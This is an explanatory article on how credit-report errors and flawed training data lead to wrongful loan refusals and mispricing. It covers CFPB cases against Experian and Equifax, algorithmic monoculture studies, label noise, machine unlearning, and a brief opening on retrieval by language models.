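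The agency has also introduced two-factor login and given companies a new manual with clearer definitions for closing complaints. It was considering a quick way for bureaus to return complaints from people who had not disputed first. Standard definitions should make the relief rates easier to compare, but comparisons with earlier years will remain difficult because a change in a company's rate in 2026 may reflect a change in how it treats people or only in how it fills in the form.

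Outsiders will also have less to check the figures against. In August 2026, the agency said it would stop publishing people's descriptions of their complaints, along with its charts of the data, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Those descriptions helped reporters and researchers see the individual cases behind a rate. An anonymous Texan, for example, wrote that a fraudulent account stayed on their report despite several disputes. Equifax gave that person relief, but Experian and TransUnion did not.

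### CFPB v. Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, ten days before it filed the Equifax order, and made similar accusations. In its announcement, the CFPB alleged that Experian ran "sham investigations", routinely accepted furnishers' answers even when they were obviously improbable, and let deleted debts reappear under a new furnisher's name. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

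The CFPB has continued its lawsuit against Experian and amended its complaint twice, while much of its other work on the bureaus has ended. In July 2024 it approved a case against TransUnion over similar practices, but it never brought the case, and settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration. In February 2025 it dropped a separate lawsuit accusing TransUnion of deceptive practices.

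The two sides spent much of the lawsuit's first year arguing over whether the CFPB had sued too late. The agency relied on an agreement that paused the deadline, but Experian argued that a related company, Experian Holdings, had signed it instead of the company being sued. The judge accepted that argument in August 2025 but let the CFPB revise its complaint, then refused to dismiss the new version in October. The dates come from the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*

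In December 2025, the CFPB asked the court to throw out five of Experian's six defences. In January 2026, the judge threw out only one, a claim that the agency had unreasonably delayed its lawsuit, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Calendar for Honorable Douglas F. McCormick, Magistrate Judge* (2026) lists a 12 May hearing on each side's request that the judge make the other hand over documents. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in July 2026, and the court had not yet decided whether Experian can meet its duty to reinvestigate by forwarding a dispute and adopting the furnisher's answer.

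## How does a wrong record become a refusal or a higher price?

An error in a credit file can affect an automated loan decision by lowering the applicant's score, triggering a rule that refuses the application outright, making the applicant's debts look higher relative to their income, or moving the applicant into a more expensive price tier. One false record can do all four at once. Many errors don't change the decision, because most applicants are not close to a cutoff.

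### Four routes into a decision

The most familiar way a wrong record leads to a refusal or a higher price is by lowering a credit score. A lender that buys only the score cannot see which entry lowered it.

Some rules apply regardless of credit score. For example, Fannie Mae requires a waiting period after a foreclosure before it will buy a new loan to the borrower, so a foreclosure reported by mistake can block an otherwise excellent application. The Nissan dealer turned Sergio Ramirez away because of an alert about his name, not because of his credit score.

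A false debt can also raise the debt-to-income ratio, which Desktop Underwriter (DU) calculates from the loan application. According to Fannie Mae, if the credit report lists an open account that the application lacks, the account is automatically copied into the application. A stranger's car loan therefore counts against the applicant unless someone notices and deletes it. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) caps the ratio at 50% for loans that go through DU. For loans that a person underwrites, the limit is 36%, or up to 45% for borrowers with high enough credit scores and savings.

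Errors also affect prices, because many lenders sort scores into bands and charge more in the lower ones. If an error lowers a borrower's score enough to raise the interest rate on a $200,000, 30-year mortgage from 6.5% to 7%, the borrower pays about $66 more a month, or $24,000 over the life of the loan. People who get the loan may never suspect that an error made it more expensive, so they have less reason to check their file than people who are refused.

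### An applicant with someone else's student loan

Suppose a woman with a score of 700 applies for that $200,000 mortgage. She earns $6,000 a month before tax, and her monthly debts would come to $1,800, including the new mortgage payment. But her file contains a $240,000 student loan that isn't hers, and it lowers her score by 85 points. The student loan's size and the drop in score match Rebecca Sheppard's case, but the other details are invented.

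The report shows no monthly payment on the false loan, so the lender must assume one. For mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, lenders use 0.5% of the balance, according to Rocket Mortgage's *FHA student loan guidelines*. On a $240,000 balance, that is $1,200 a month. Suppose her lender uses the same formula, requires a score of at least 620 and allows a debt-to-income ratio of up to 50%.

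| | Without the false loan | With the false loan |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 700 | 615 |
| Monthly debts | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30% | 50% |
| Minimum score of 620 | Passes by 80 points | Fails by 5 points |
| Maximum ratio of 50% | Passes easily | Passes with nothing to spare |

The lender refuses her because of the score. Fannie Mae dropped DU's minimum score of 620 in November 2025, so a 620 cut-off would now be the lender's own rule. Fannie Mae lets lenders be stricter than its guide requires if they treat similar loans alike.

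She might then find a lender with no minimum score that charges her half a percentage point more. The higher rate would add $66 to her monthly debt payments, bringing them to $3,066, or 51% of her income, and this lender would refuse her because of that ratio.

If she convinces the lender that the loan isn't hers, the lender can delete it from the application, which brings the ratio back to 30%. But her score stays at 615 until the bureau corrects the file and the lender orders a new score.

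The damage also depends on how the lender counts the debt. The FHA once required lenders to count 2% of a deferred student loan's balance as a monthly debt, according to HUD (2021), the FHA's parent department. Under that rule, the false loan would have added $4,800 a month and raised her monthly debts to 110% of her income. Even now, Fannie Mae's system and that of its main competitor, Freddie Mac, may differ on whether to approve the same loan. Better's *How lenders count student loans in your DTI* therefore advises borrowers whose required payment is $0 to ask which system the lender will use.

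### Why a small error can matter more than a large one

If her true score had been 710, the same error would have left her at 625, and she would have met the first lender's minimum. An error causes a refusal only if it pushes the score below a cut-off that the true score would have met. A three-point error can therefore disqualify someone whose true score is 622, even though someone at 780 could lose 100 points and still qualify.

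If applicants' scores were spread evenly from 550 to 850, an error that lowered scores by 10 points would push about 3% of applicants below a cut-off of 620, and an 85-point drop would push about 28% below it. Pricing uses several cut-offs, so more people are close to one. If price bands were 40 points wide, the same 10-point drop would move about a quarter of people into a worse band. Errors of this size should therefore raise prices far more often than they cause refusals. Even so, a wrong score often crosses no cut-off. In the FTC's 2012 study, 13% of participants had a score that changed after a dispute, but only 5% moved to a better tier.

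Debt-to-income ratios have similar thresholds, including one at 45%. In Fannie Mae's examples, the lender must run the application through DU again if newly found debts raise the ratio from 44% to 46%, but not if they raise it from 46% to 48%.

### The Equifax scoring fault of 2022

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. According to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), the company had put "test code" on a live system. As a result, some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one.

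A frozen date in the software can distort credit scores because many attributes measure time. Suppose a borrower last paid late on 1 March 2021 and applies for a loan on 1 April 2022, 13 months later. If the software's date is stuck at 1 January 2022, it counts only ten months. A model that raises scores once a full year has passed since the last late payment would then give the borrower too low a score. A frozen date could also make a score too high, for example if the software ignored a late payment because it happened after that date.

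The CFPB found that Equifax sold wrong attributes as well as wrong scores, so other companies' scores based on those attributes could also be wrong. The CFPB dates the end of the fault to 8 April, two days later than Equifax does. Equifax's analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

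In August 2022, the company had told the public that fewer than 300,000 people had a score "shift" of at least 25 points (Equifax, 2022). The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes scores that rose. Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some scores moved by more than 20 points in either direction. If the larger figure does include increases, as many as 160,000 people may have looked at least 25 points safer than they were, and lenders may have undercharged some of them.

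Equifax said that most scores had not changed. That fits with a Freddie Mac alert that about 12% of scores may have been wrong, reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. But Equifax sells so many scores that even a small share can affect a lot of people. According to Fortune (2022), the Wall Street Journal reported that millions of people had inaccurate scores, citing bank executives and others familiar with the matter.

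Much less is known about the loans. The Washington Times (2022) reported that lenders had rejected some applications because of scores that were too low and had charged some customers the wrong rates. The CFPB wrote that thousands of people may have received worse terms. Equifax said only a small number of those whose scores shifted may have received a different decision. It added that lenders sometimes use several scores and may consider other factors, such as savings and employment.

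The estimate of "thousands" seems low compared with the number of wrong scores. If every lender had relied on Equifax's score alone and used price bands 40 points wide, a 10-point drop would have moved about 150,000 of the 600,000 people into a worse band. Lenders' use of other information probably explains part of the gap. The estimate may also be too low, since neither Equifax's statement nor the CFPB's order includes a loan-by-loan count.

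Borrowers had almost no way to discover the problem themselves. The fault affected scores and attributes but left credit reports unchanged, so someone who checked their report would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax sent lenders corrected scores and advised people who thought the fault had affected them to contact their lender. But it didn't make its public statement until August, nearly four months after the fix. By then, someone who had been refused a car loan in March had probably bought a different car or given up.

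### When three lenders use the same file

If one lender refuses a person, they can usually try another. This helps less when the second lender is likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose people who deserve a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If the mistakes all come from the same errors in a shared file, all three lenders refuse the same 5% of people, which is 400 times as many.

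| Wrong refusals per person | People, if mistakes are independent | People, if lenders share one file |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,737 | 95,000 |
| One | 13,538 | 0 |
| Two | 712 | 0 |
| Three | 13 | 5,000 |

The lenders make 15,000 wrong refusals in both cases. Sharing a file reduces the number of people wrongly refused at least once from about 14,300 to 5,000, but none of those 5,000 can get a loan. Each lender's error rate is 5% either way, so a regulator who checked the lenders one at a time would see no difference. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore proposes that designers of such systems consider both each model's accuracy and the chance that all the models fail the same person.

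Actual lenders fall between these extremes. They may buy reports from different bureaus and apply different rules, but a furnisher that reports to all three bureaus can put the same mistake in each.

### Research on correlated refusals

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm or similar ones. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes this to the cost of building a system, which few organisations can afford.

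In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can harm the organisations that use it. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other, and each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, but if both use it, they hire worse candidates on average than if both had used their own. This is because firms that share a ranking overlook the same good candidates, whom one of them might have spotted with its own ranking.

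Tests on credit data also suggest that sharing concentrates mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, used records of 1,000 German credit contracts to train pairs of models. One model in each pair predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and the other predicted whether the amount exceeded 2,000. Some pairs learned from the same sample of contracts, others from separate samples. The researchers then divided the share of people whom both models got wrong by the share expected if the mistakes were independent:

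H = P(all models fail the same person) ÷ (product of the models' failure rates)

A value of 1 means that the models fail the same people no more often than they would by chance. In the example of three lenders that share one file, H is 0.05 ÷ 0.000125, or 400.

Pairs trained on the same sample generally had a higher H than other pairs, although their overall error rates were almost the same. The pattern had exceptions and faded as the samples grew. In similar tests on photographs, models built on a shared general-purpose model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The experiment tested shared training data, not a wrong record about the applicant. A wrong record should link decisions more directly, because it can cause errors even in models that have nothing else in common.

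The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that screened candidates with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model then decided whether to recommend them, and several jobs might share the same model. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications for each position.

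At that rate, if decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have received no recommendation, but 10% did. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% received none, compared with an expected rate of roughly 0.02%. The researchers' own comparison, which used each job's separate rejection rate, also showed more applicants with no recommendation than chance would produce.

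They also looked at an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect, because those firms used a variety of screening methods and the researchers had to treat slightly different applications as coming from the same person. Still, it suggests that not all hiring produces the pattern seen at pymetrics.

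This is probably partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry those results into every application to a pymetrics client for almost a year, much as a borrower carries a false default from lender to lender. But the study doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes. Some of the people every model rejected may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for.

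Applying more widely helped. When the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the models, each person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete failure below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

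### Does sharing shut out more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about firms sharing an algorithm. They emphasise that the loss identified in the 2021 paper, which Raghavan co-wrote, is modest and arises only under particular conditions. Their main point is that 90 firms with one job each will hire 90 people whether or not they share an algorithm, so sharing changes who misses out but not how many people do. They extend the argument to lending by assuming that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, so a loan refused to one person goes to another.

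The assumption that the number of loans is fixed fits some lenders better than others. A mortgage lender that sells its loans to Fannie Mae gets its money back and can lend it again, so its cut-off may limit its lending more than its funds do. If errors push good applicants below the cut-off, it may make fewer loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed cut-off, separate algorithms would give more people a chance. Even if the number of loans stays the same, a wrong file means the loan goes to the wrong person, and when lenders share that file, the same person loses out each time.

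Sharing also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan note that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines every outcome, and the same should apply to a fault like the one at Equifax. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that results become more efficient overall when organisations rank applicants more similarly. But if rankings agree more closely for one group than another, inequality between the groups may grow.

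### How one refusal leads to another

A wrongful refusal can damage a person's file even if nobody adds another error. Suppose two equally reliable people apply for their first car loan, and the lender refuses one of them because of a false debt in collection. Five years later, the approved applicant has 60 on-time payments on record and the refused applicant has none. A later lender may reasonably be less sure that the refused applicant will repay. That applicant cannot dispute the missing payments as an error, because they were never made.

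A wrong record can also affect credit a customer already has. A card issuer that sees a false default might cut the customer's limit from $10,000 to $4,000. If the customer owes $2,000, the share of available credit in use rises from 20% to 50%, and other lenders will see that higher figure. The figure is accurate, and deleting the false default does not restore the old limit. Applying for credit elsewhere can also affect a later mortgage application, since Fannie Mae's guide includes recent attempts to obtain new credit in its credit assessment.

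The lender doesn't learn from its mistake either, because it sees only whether the people it accepted repay. Hedden and Raghavan studied this problem by simulating 1,000 people who chose, one after another, between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. If the better option started with a few unlucky results, people could stop choosing it and never discover that they were wrong. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

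The authors call this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but they did not test it on loans. They also point out that a little experimentation can prevent the problem. For example, a lender could approve a few applicants just below its cut-off and see whether they repay.

### Three bureaus, manual review and human judgment

Lenders can reduce the effect of an error at one bureau by using the median of the scores from all three. Suppose an applicant's scores are 695, 700 and 705 before the false student loan is added to one file, the one used for the 705 score. That score falls to 620, but the median falls only from 700 to 695. According to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), DU's old minimum for joint applicants was based on the average of their median scores.

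Hedden and Raghavan's simulations support the general idea. Firms made better choices when they averaged their independent estimates of each candidate than when each relied on its own. The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If the student loan is in all three files, as in Sheppard's case, the median falls too.

Combining credit files can also make an error more harmful. A merged report may include debts from any of the three bureaus, so a false debt at one bureau can count in full towards the debt-to-income ratio while barely affecting the median credit score. The lender may need a person to spot the error.

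Manual underwriting is another way around a wrong record, though Fannie Mae accepts it only for some types of loan. If the underwriter accepted the invented applicant's evidence and left out the false loan, her ratio would be 30%, within the 36% limit for manual underwriting. Otherwise it would be 50%, above even the 45% allowed as an exception, which is a stricter limit than DU's.

People also make mistakes, and many people make some of the same ones. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. These studies are about hiring, not lending, but they are a reason not to assume that human decisions are fair or independent. However, bias varies between organisations. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview.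 An applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may therefore do better at the next, but that is less likely for someone with the same false debt in all three credit files.

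## What happens when a model is trained on wrong data?

The false student loan in the mortgage example was a wrong input in one woman's file, and it harmed only her application. Errors in a scoring model's training data can affect everyone the model scores, including people whose own files are correct. The training data consist of old credit files and a record of what each person did next, usually whether they defaulted. Analysts use software to find the formula that best links the two, so errors in either can change the formula.

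One false record among millions has almost no effect on the model. The effect of many false records depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, and on whether they are in the attributes or in the recorded outcome.

### Defaults that never happened

Suppose a store-card lender has 10,000 customers, and 500 of them default within two years. A fault in its ledger marks 3% of the 9,500 who paid, or 285 people, as having defaulted. A model trained on this data, which shows 785 defaults, will estimate the cardholders' average default rate at 7.85% instead of 5%. A bank that uses the model and rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 6% will turn away typical cardholders, most of whom have nothing wrong in their files.

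If every lender made this mistake at the same rate, a true risk of p would appear in the data as p + 0.03 × (1 − p). A 2% risk would look like 4.9%, and a 10% risk like 12.7%. Everyone would seem riskier, but the order of borrowers would stay the same, so a score that only ranks people would barely change. The mistake at a single lender is worse for its customers because it ranks them lower relative to everyone else.

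Recording real defaults as paid does much less damage in this example. If the lender did this to 3% of its 500 real defaults, only 15 records would be wrong, and the recorded default rate would fall from 5% to 4.85%. By contrast, the 285 false defaults make up 36% of all defaults in the training data. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels (the recorded outcomes), cites experiments in which adding errors only to the rarer outcome hardly affected the models, probably because there were so few such cases.

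Random errors in an attribute weaken its link to the outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers have paid late, and 20% of them default, compared with 4% of the rest. If the files wrongly show a late payment for 45 of the other 900, the group marked "late" grows to 145, of whom about 22 default. The model then learns that a late payment means a 15% risk of default. It rates the 45 wrongly marked borrowers as almost four times as risky as they are and underestimates the risk of those who did pay late.

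Researchers have measured the effect of bad labels by deliberately adding errors to credit data. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025), swapping 30% of the labels cut one standard model's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.62, and swapping half cut it to 0.24. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases that the model catches. These error rates are far higher than any found in studies of credit reports, so the experiment is little help in estimating the harm from realistic errors. It also spread the errors without regard to lender, whereas a faulty ledger concentrates them in one lender's records.

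### Why a test can hide the fault

Analysts normally test a model on records kept out of the training data. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it doesn't catch the store-card fault if the test records come from the same ledger. The faulty model predicts 785 defaults per 10,000 customers and the test records also show 785, so the model looks well calibrated. A correct model would predict 500 and seem to have missed 285 defaults, so an analyst who trusted the test would choose the faulty one.

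*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used software to find apps that probably had the wrong label, then trained models without them. It scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random app that Google removed above a random app that it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the suspect apps never raised the AUC above its starting value of about 0.79. The paper gives three reasons. The test set still contained wrong labels, so correct predictions could lower a model's score. Fewer than one in a hundred labels were suspect, and some of the apps left out were hard cases that the model needed.

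Automatic cleaning can itself distort credit data. Software usually looks for outcomes that seem unlikely given the rest of the record, so it can mistake a real default by a borrower with a good history for an error. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that one such filter deleted real defaults at different rates for different income groups. Relabelling suspect records instead of deleting them can introduce new errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out. A safer check would be to compare a sample of test records with evidence from outside the furnisher's ledger, such as borrowers' bank statements. This is slow, but checking even a few hundred records from each large furnisher could reveal a fault as big as the one in the example.

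### Credit scores that predict less well for some groups

The best-known study of how data quality affects lending models is about a related problem, files that contain too little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) compared how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants. Their data were anonymised TransUnion files on 50 million people, linked to property records and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income.

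Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the next two years. This substitute is imperfect, because only 35% of approved applicants who fell behind on the mortgage also fell that far behind on another loan. But it lets them measure approved and rejected applicants the same way.

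The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, or 7% lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones, or 9% lower. These percentages understate the gaps, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's advantage over guessing was about 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income ones.

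One possible cause was the scoring model. US law bars lenders from using race in such models, and a model fitted mostly to data from the majority might predict less accurately for other people. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants. The table shows the AUC for VantageScore and for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on applicants who were not in the training data.

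| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| XGBoost, groups given equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Using separate models and equal weights for the groups made almost no difference to the gap in accuracy, which suggests that the data caused it. Scores were less accurate for people with few accounts, a short history or a past default, and minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have such files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. These differences in credit files explained roughly half of the gap between groups.

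The other half was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce this half. In a June 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and Nelson suggest that some people's first default is harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes are less stable.

"Noise" in this study means anything that makes a score a poor guide to risk, so it doesn't measure factual error. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes it as "misleading data", which could wrongly suggest that the data are false. A 22-year-old with one card and a spotless, accurate file has a noisy score because the file is thin, meaning it holds little credit history, and correcting every error would not add more. False entries also add noise, and the FTC found twice as many score-changing corrections among black participants as among white ones, but Blattner and Nelson's method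 can't separate the noise caused by errors from the rest.

### How much weight should a lender give a score?

Blattner and Nelson then built a model of how a lender should use an imprecise score. In it, the score equals the applicant's true risk plus a random error. A lender that has only the score and knows how noisy it is should estimate an applicant's risk like this:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V ÷ (V + N)

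V is the variance of true risk in the group (how much people really differ), and N is the variance of the noise. The noisier the score, the more the lender should rely on the group's average.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise, its typical size, was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose that in one group the standard deviation of the noise is half that of true risk. If the variance of true risk, V, is 1, then the variance of the noise, N, is 0.25, and the weight, V ÷ (V + N), is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. In a group with the same V but a noise standard deviation 2.2 times as large, N is 1.21 and the weight falls to 0.45.

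If both groups average 680, an applicant with a score of 760 counts as 744 in the first group and 716 in the second. A lender with a cut-off of 720 would accept the first and refuse the second. The noise helps an applicant who scores 600, whose estimate is 616 in the first group and 644 in the second. Imprecise data therefore hurt the safest borrowers in a group and help the riskiest.

The starting value in this example is invented and exaggerates the effect. In Blattner and Nelson's estimates, true risk varied far more than noise. The variances of risk and noise were 28.73 and 0.50 among non-minority applicants, and 15.96 and 2.46 among minority applicants. These estimates imply that a lender using only the score would give it a weight of about 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants.

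They also simulated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone while the real differences in risk stayed the same. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, which cut the gap with other applicants from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. For low-income applicants, the gap barely changed, from 17.8 points to 17.0, partly because more precise scores exposed some bad risks that lenders had been accepting. The paper's summary says equal precision could cut gaps in approval by about half, but that holds only for minority applicants.

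In another simulation relevant to automated lending, the rate of wrongful refusals for minority applicants rose from 9.7% to 14.0% when lenders could see only the credit score. Other information, such as the size of the down payment, partly makes up for a poor score.

These results assume that the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are, although a real lender may not use race to adjust them. To estimate the risk of people close to the cut-off, the researchers relied on banks lending more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. That effect was statistically weak for low-income borrowers, so the figures for them are less certain.

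### Would a better model help?

For *Credit Scores* (2024), Albanesi and Vamossy trained a machine-learning model on Experian files from a representative panel of one million households and compared it with a standard credit score. The model's average AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and they present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson.

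The two papers conflict less than that suggests. In Blattner and Nelson's table, XGBoost also beats VantageScore by more for minority applicants (0.066) than for others (0.058), and it predicts minority applicants' defaults slightly better than VantageScore predicts everyone else's. But most of the gap in accuracy between the groups remains when XGBoost is used for both. A lender that improved its model could therefore make fewer mistakes about people with thin files, but it would still make more mistakes about them than about other people.

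Newer evidence shows that scores can also be wrong on average for a racial group. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, so they did not have to guess people's race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments within four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. They note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper finds no such difference among mortgage applicants.

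Noise alone can produce a difference in this direction. In Bakker and colleagues' data, the average score was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. Suppose a White person and a Black person both score 650. If a lender should give that score a weight of 0.8 and the group average a weight of 0.2, its best estimate would be 664 for the White person and 644 for the Black person.

Errors in the recorded outcomes may also contribute. Much of the delinquency that Bakker and colleagues counted was unpaid phone, television and utility bills in collection. People in the FTC's study often disputed such entries, and non-white participants had more of them. If some of those debts were false, the data would record defaults that never happened, more often for one group than another. Nobody has measured how much of the 14-point difference this could explain. Albanesi and Vamossy left collections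 out of their definition of default, so this problem affects their results less.

### Correcting a model that has already learned from the error

When a bureau deletes a false debt, the person's next score uses the corrected file, but the scoring formula does not change. Training data are also old, because analysts must wait to see who defaults. For example, Albanesi and Vamossy's predictions for the second quarter of 2008 came from a model trained on files from two years earlier. Correcting today's file does not correct the stored copy used for training unless someone makes the change there too.

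Correcting one of the store-card lender's 285 false defaults would hardly change the recorded default rate, lowering it from 7.85% to 7.84%. Correcting all of them is worth doing because it would bring the rate back to 5%.

The most reliable method is to correct the data and train the model again. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names storage as the main drawback, since the owner must keep the full dataset. The paper also shows that deleting records need not cost much accuracy. For certain simple models, the expected loss after retraining is at most proportional to

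1/n + (m/n)²

where n is the number of training records and m the number deleted. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty from learning on a limited sample. With a million records, deletions add as much again only when they reach 1,000, even if someone picks the most damaging ones to delete.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence on a model without full retraining, and it can be much faster. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining an image classifier took 701 seconds, while the paper's own method took 60 and the fastest alternative took 7.8. These times are approximate because other jobs were running on the same processor. On a table of purchase records in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025), the fastest method listed took about a fiftieth as long as retraining.

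The quick methods for making a model forget data don't fully reproduce the effect of retraining. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested several of them on a model that had to forget 1% of its training examples. A model that has forgotten an example should do no better on it than on a new one.

| Model | Accuracy on examples to forget | Accuracy on examples to keep | Accuracy on new examples |
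|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Retrained without the 1% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| NegGrad, which trains against the examples | 96% | 99% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining examples | 76% | 92% | 67% |

NegGrad left most of the memory in place. Fine-tuning seemed to remove it, but also made the model worse at everything else. For a lender, removing the effect of a few old mistakes this way could cause new mistakes about thousands of applicants.

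*Learning to Unlearn* (2026) describes another approach, called SISA, which prepares for deletions by dividing the training data into parts and training a model on each. When a record has to be removed, only the model trained on its part needs retraining. But *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that SISA took more computation on average than full retraining in tests with random forests, which combine many decision trees. SISA also suits single deletions better than bulk ones. If the store-card lender's 285 false defaults were spread at random over 20 parts, every part would almost certainly contain some, so all 20 models would need retraining.

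*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) shows theoretically that the error added by unlearning depends on the share of the data to be forgotten and on how much those data differ from the rest. A faulty batch from a large furnisher could be both large and unusual, so the errors most worth removing may be the hardest to unlearn. The method's practical advantage over retraining is that it needs only the trained model, the records to forget and a small sample of the others.

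Most of these experiments used images or general-purpose datasets. Credit models often use tree ensembles like those Blattner and Nelson tested, and *FUTURE* (2025) offers an unlearning method for them. But the case for unlearning seems weak in ordinary credit scoring. These models are small enough to retrain, and unlearning only removes a record, whereas a borrower with a false default needs the record corrected. Removing the store-card lender's 285 false defaults from the data would also remove 285 good payers, so the default rate would be 500 out of 9,715, or 5.15%.

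### Tracing an output back to its training records

No one can correct a model until they suspect something is wrong with it. Training-data attribution is an attempt to identify which training records most influenced an output, such as one applicant's score. The direct way is to remove a record, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Doing this for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, the dataset behind the 701-second figure, would take more than a year.

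Faster methods estimate how a small change in one record's weight would alter the model, without retraining it. The estimate can also be used for unlearning, which is removing a record's influence from a trained model, because it shows roughly what to subtract. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* takes this approach. Shortcuts do not always save time, since an older method called Fisher took longer than retraining in the paper's comparison.

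Attribution would be of limited use to a refused applicant, because a score usually reflects small contributions from many strangers' records, and an error in the applicant's own file is more likely to matter and easier to fix. It could help a lender more if the training data still show which furnisher supplied each record. Each of the 285 false defaults moves the card's default rate by a hundredth of a percentage point and would look unremarkable alone, but grouping them by furnisher would show a combined effect of almost three points.

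## What happens when a language model retrieves wrong data?

In retrieval, software looks up outside documents or database records and gives them to a language model as it answers. If the software looks up a firm's record each time someone asks about the firm, the model can give a better answer as soon as the provider corrects that record. By contrast, a lender that trained its scoring model on false defaults has to correct the data and train the model again. Retrieval makes errors in the source easier to fix, but it also introduces new errors. The software can find the wrong firm or read an old copy, and the model can attach a true statement to the wrong name.

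### From a question to an answer

Suppose a timber yard asks an AI assistant whether to let Northgate Builders, an invented firm, have $20,000 of goods on 30 days' credit. The model probably learned nothing about such a small firm in training, so it writes a request for the firm's payment history. A program sends the request to a business-information provider, whose software works out which company the name refers to and returns a record. The program then adds the record to the prompt, the text from which the model writes its answer, alongside the timber yard's question.

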